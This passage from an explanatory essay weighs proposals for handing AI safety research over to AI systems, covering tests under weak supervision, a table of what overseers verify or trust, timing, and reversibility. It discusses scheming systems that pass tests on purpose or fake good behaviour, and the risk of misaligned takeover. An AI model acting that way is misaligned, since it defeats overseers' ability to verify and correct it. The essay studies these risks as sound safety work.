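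The first system could be imperfect and still start a process that corrects itself, if it were good enough to make its successors wiser and better aligned. The essay calls this range of starting points a "basin of good deference", but says it is unclear how the basin works or how easy it is to reach.

Developers would test for these qualities in fields where people can judge the results, as Carlsmith also suggests, and in trial projects. They could ask a system to reproduce unpublished safety research. They could also train models with deliberately weak supervision and measure how well the models behave on tasks that require better supervision to grade. If behaviour depended heavily on the quality of supervision, it would probably get worse on tasks that nobody can grade.

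However, *how do we more safely defer to ais* assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming by other means, because a scheming system could pass these tests on purpose. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page proposes handing over less, with people planning the broad direction in advance and deferring mostly on how to carry it out.

The proposals differ in what they ask people to verify:

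| Proposal | What the overseer has to verify | What the overseer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding verdict by verdict | The record on similar questions, and the stakes | That the new question resembles the old ones |
| One-time handoff | That the system outperforms people at all the remaining work and isn't faking good behaviour | Its conduct on work far beyond anything people tested |
| Iterated handoff | That the first system can build and check a slightly better one | Every later check, which one AI system makes of another |
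| AI adviser | Samples of its research and logs | The parts nobody read, and its honesty about itself |
| Full deference, as in Redwood Research's essay | The absence of scheming, and good judgment in fields where people can grade it | That the judgment carries over to questions nobody can grade |
| Deferring only on implementation | The overall plan | That the work follows the plan |

### Early or late?

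Redwood Research would hand research over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and probably less likely to scheme. Systems no cleverer than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so waiting for stronger ones would gain little. Supporters of an early handoff add that checking difficult conceptual work can take people nearly as long as doing it, so close supervision could cancel most of the gain in speed.

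The essay recommends handing over to AI systems only when a developer is in a hurry, and says that having more time would be much better. Its rough guess is that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance, though well short of 99%, of managing the risks if they had about a month's lead over other dangers. This estimate excludes the chance that the start goes badly. The case for handing over therefore depends on the alternatives being worse, for instance because a reckless rival is close behind.

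Under the formula for stakes, if the danger of waiting while a rival moves ahead tripled the gain from a correct "safe to deploy" verdict, the loss from a wrong one would be 33 times the gain instead of 99, and the threshold would fall from 99% to about 97%. A developer still couldn't act on weak evidence, and it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger from its rivals.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. By default, the company would stop increasing its models' general abilities at the minimum level for handoff. It would use most of its lead to make the handoff safe and leave the rest for the AI systems. It might stop sooner if it couldn't control stronger models, or continue if the research was held back more by weak AI than by limited human understanding. Even so,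 the roadmap says a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. It also predicts that real companies will do worse, by building stronger systems too quickly and leaving people nominally in charge who can no longer follow events.

A company has good reasons to wait if it can. Handing over to a scheming system in the first month rules out anything that might have helped in the next five, such as an agreement between companies, government action or a rival's failure. The systems may also lack the judgment they need. In *ai 2040 plan a*, one author accepts that making AI philosophically competent enough for a handoff may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

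A handoff might be reversible. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return decisions to people, for example if they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake or that they couldn't keep their successors trustworthy. It therefore advises against dismantling human institutions. A commenter replies that the institutions could survive on paper while the people in them lost their skills, much as Lange warned. Their reviews of an AI system's proposals might sound competent long after they had become unable to write their own proposals. The research team could guard against this by continuing to choose and run some projects without consulting the system, even when the system's choices were better.
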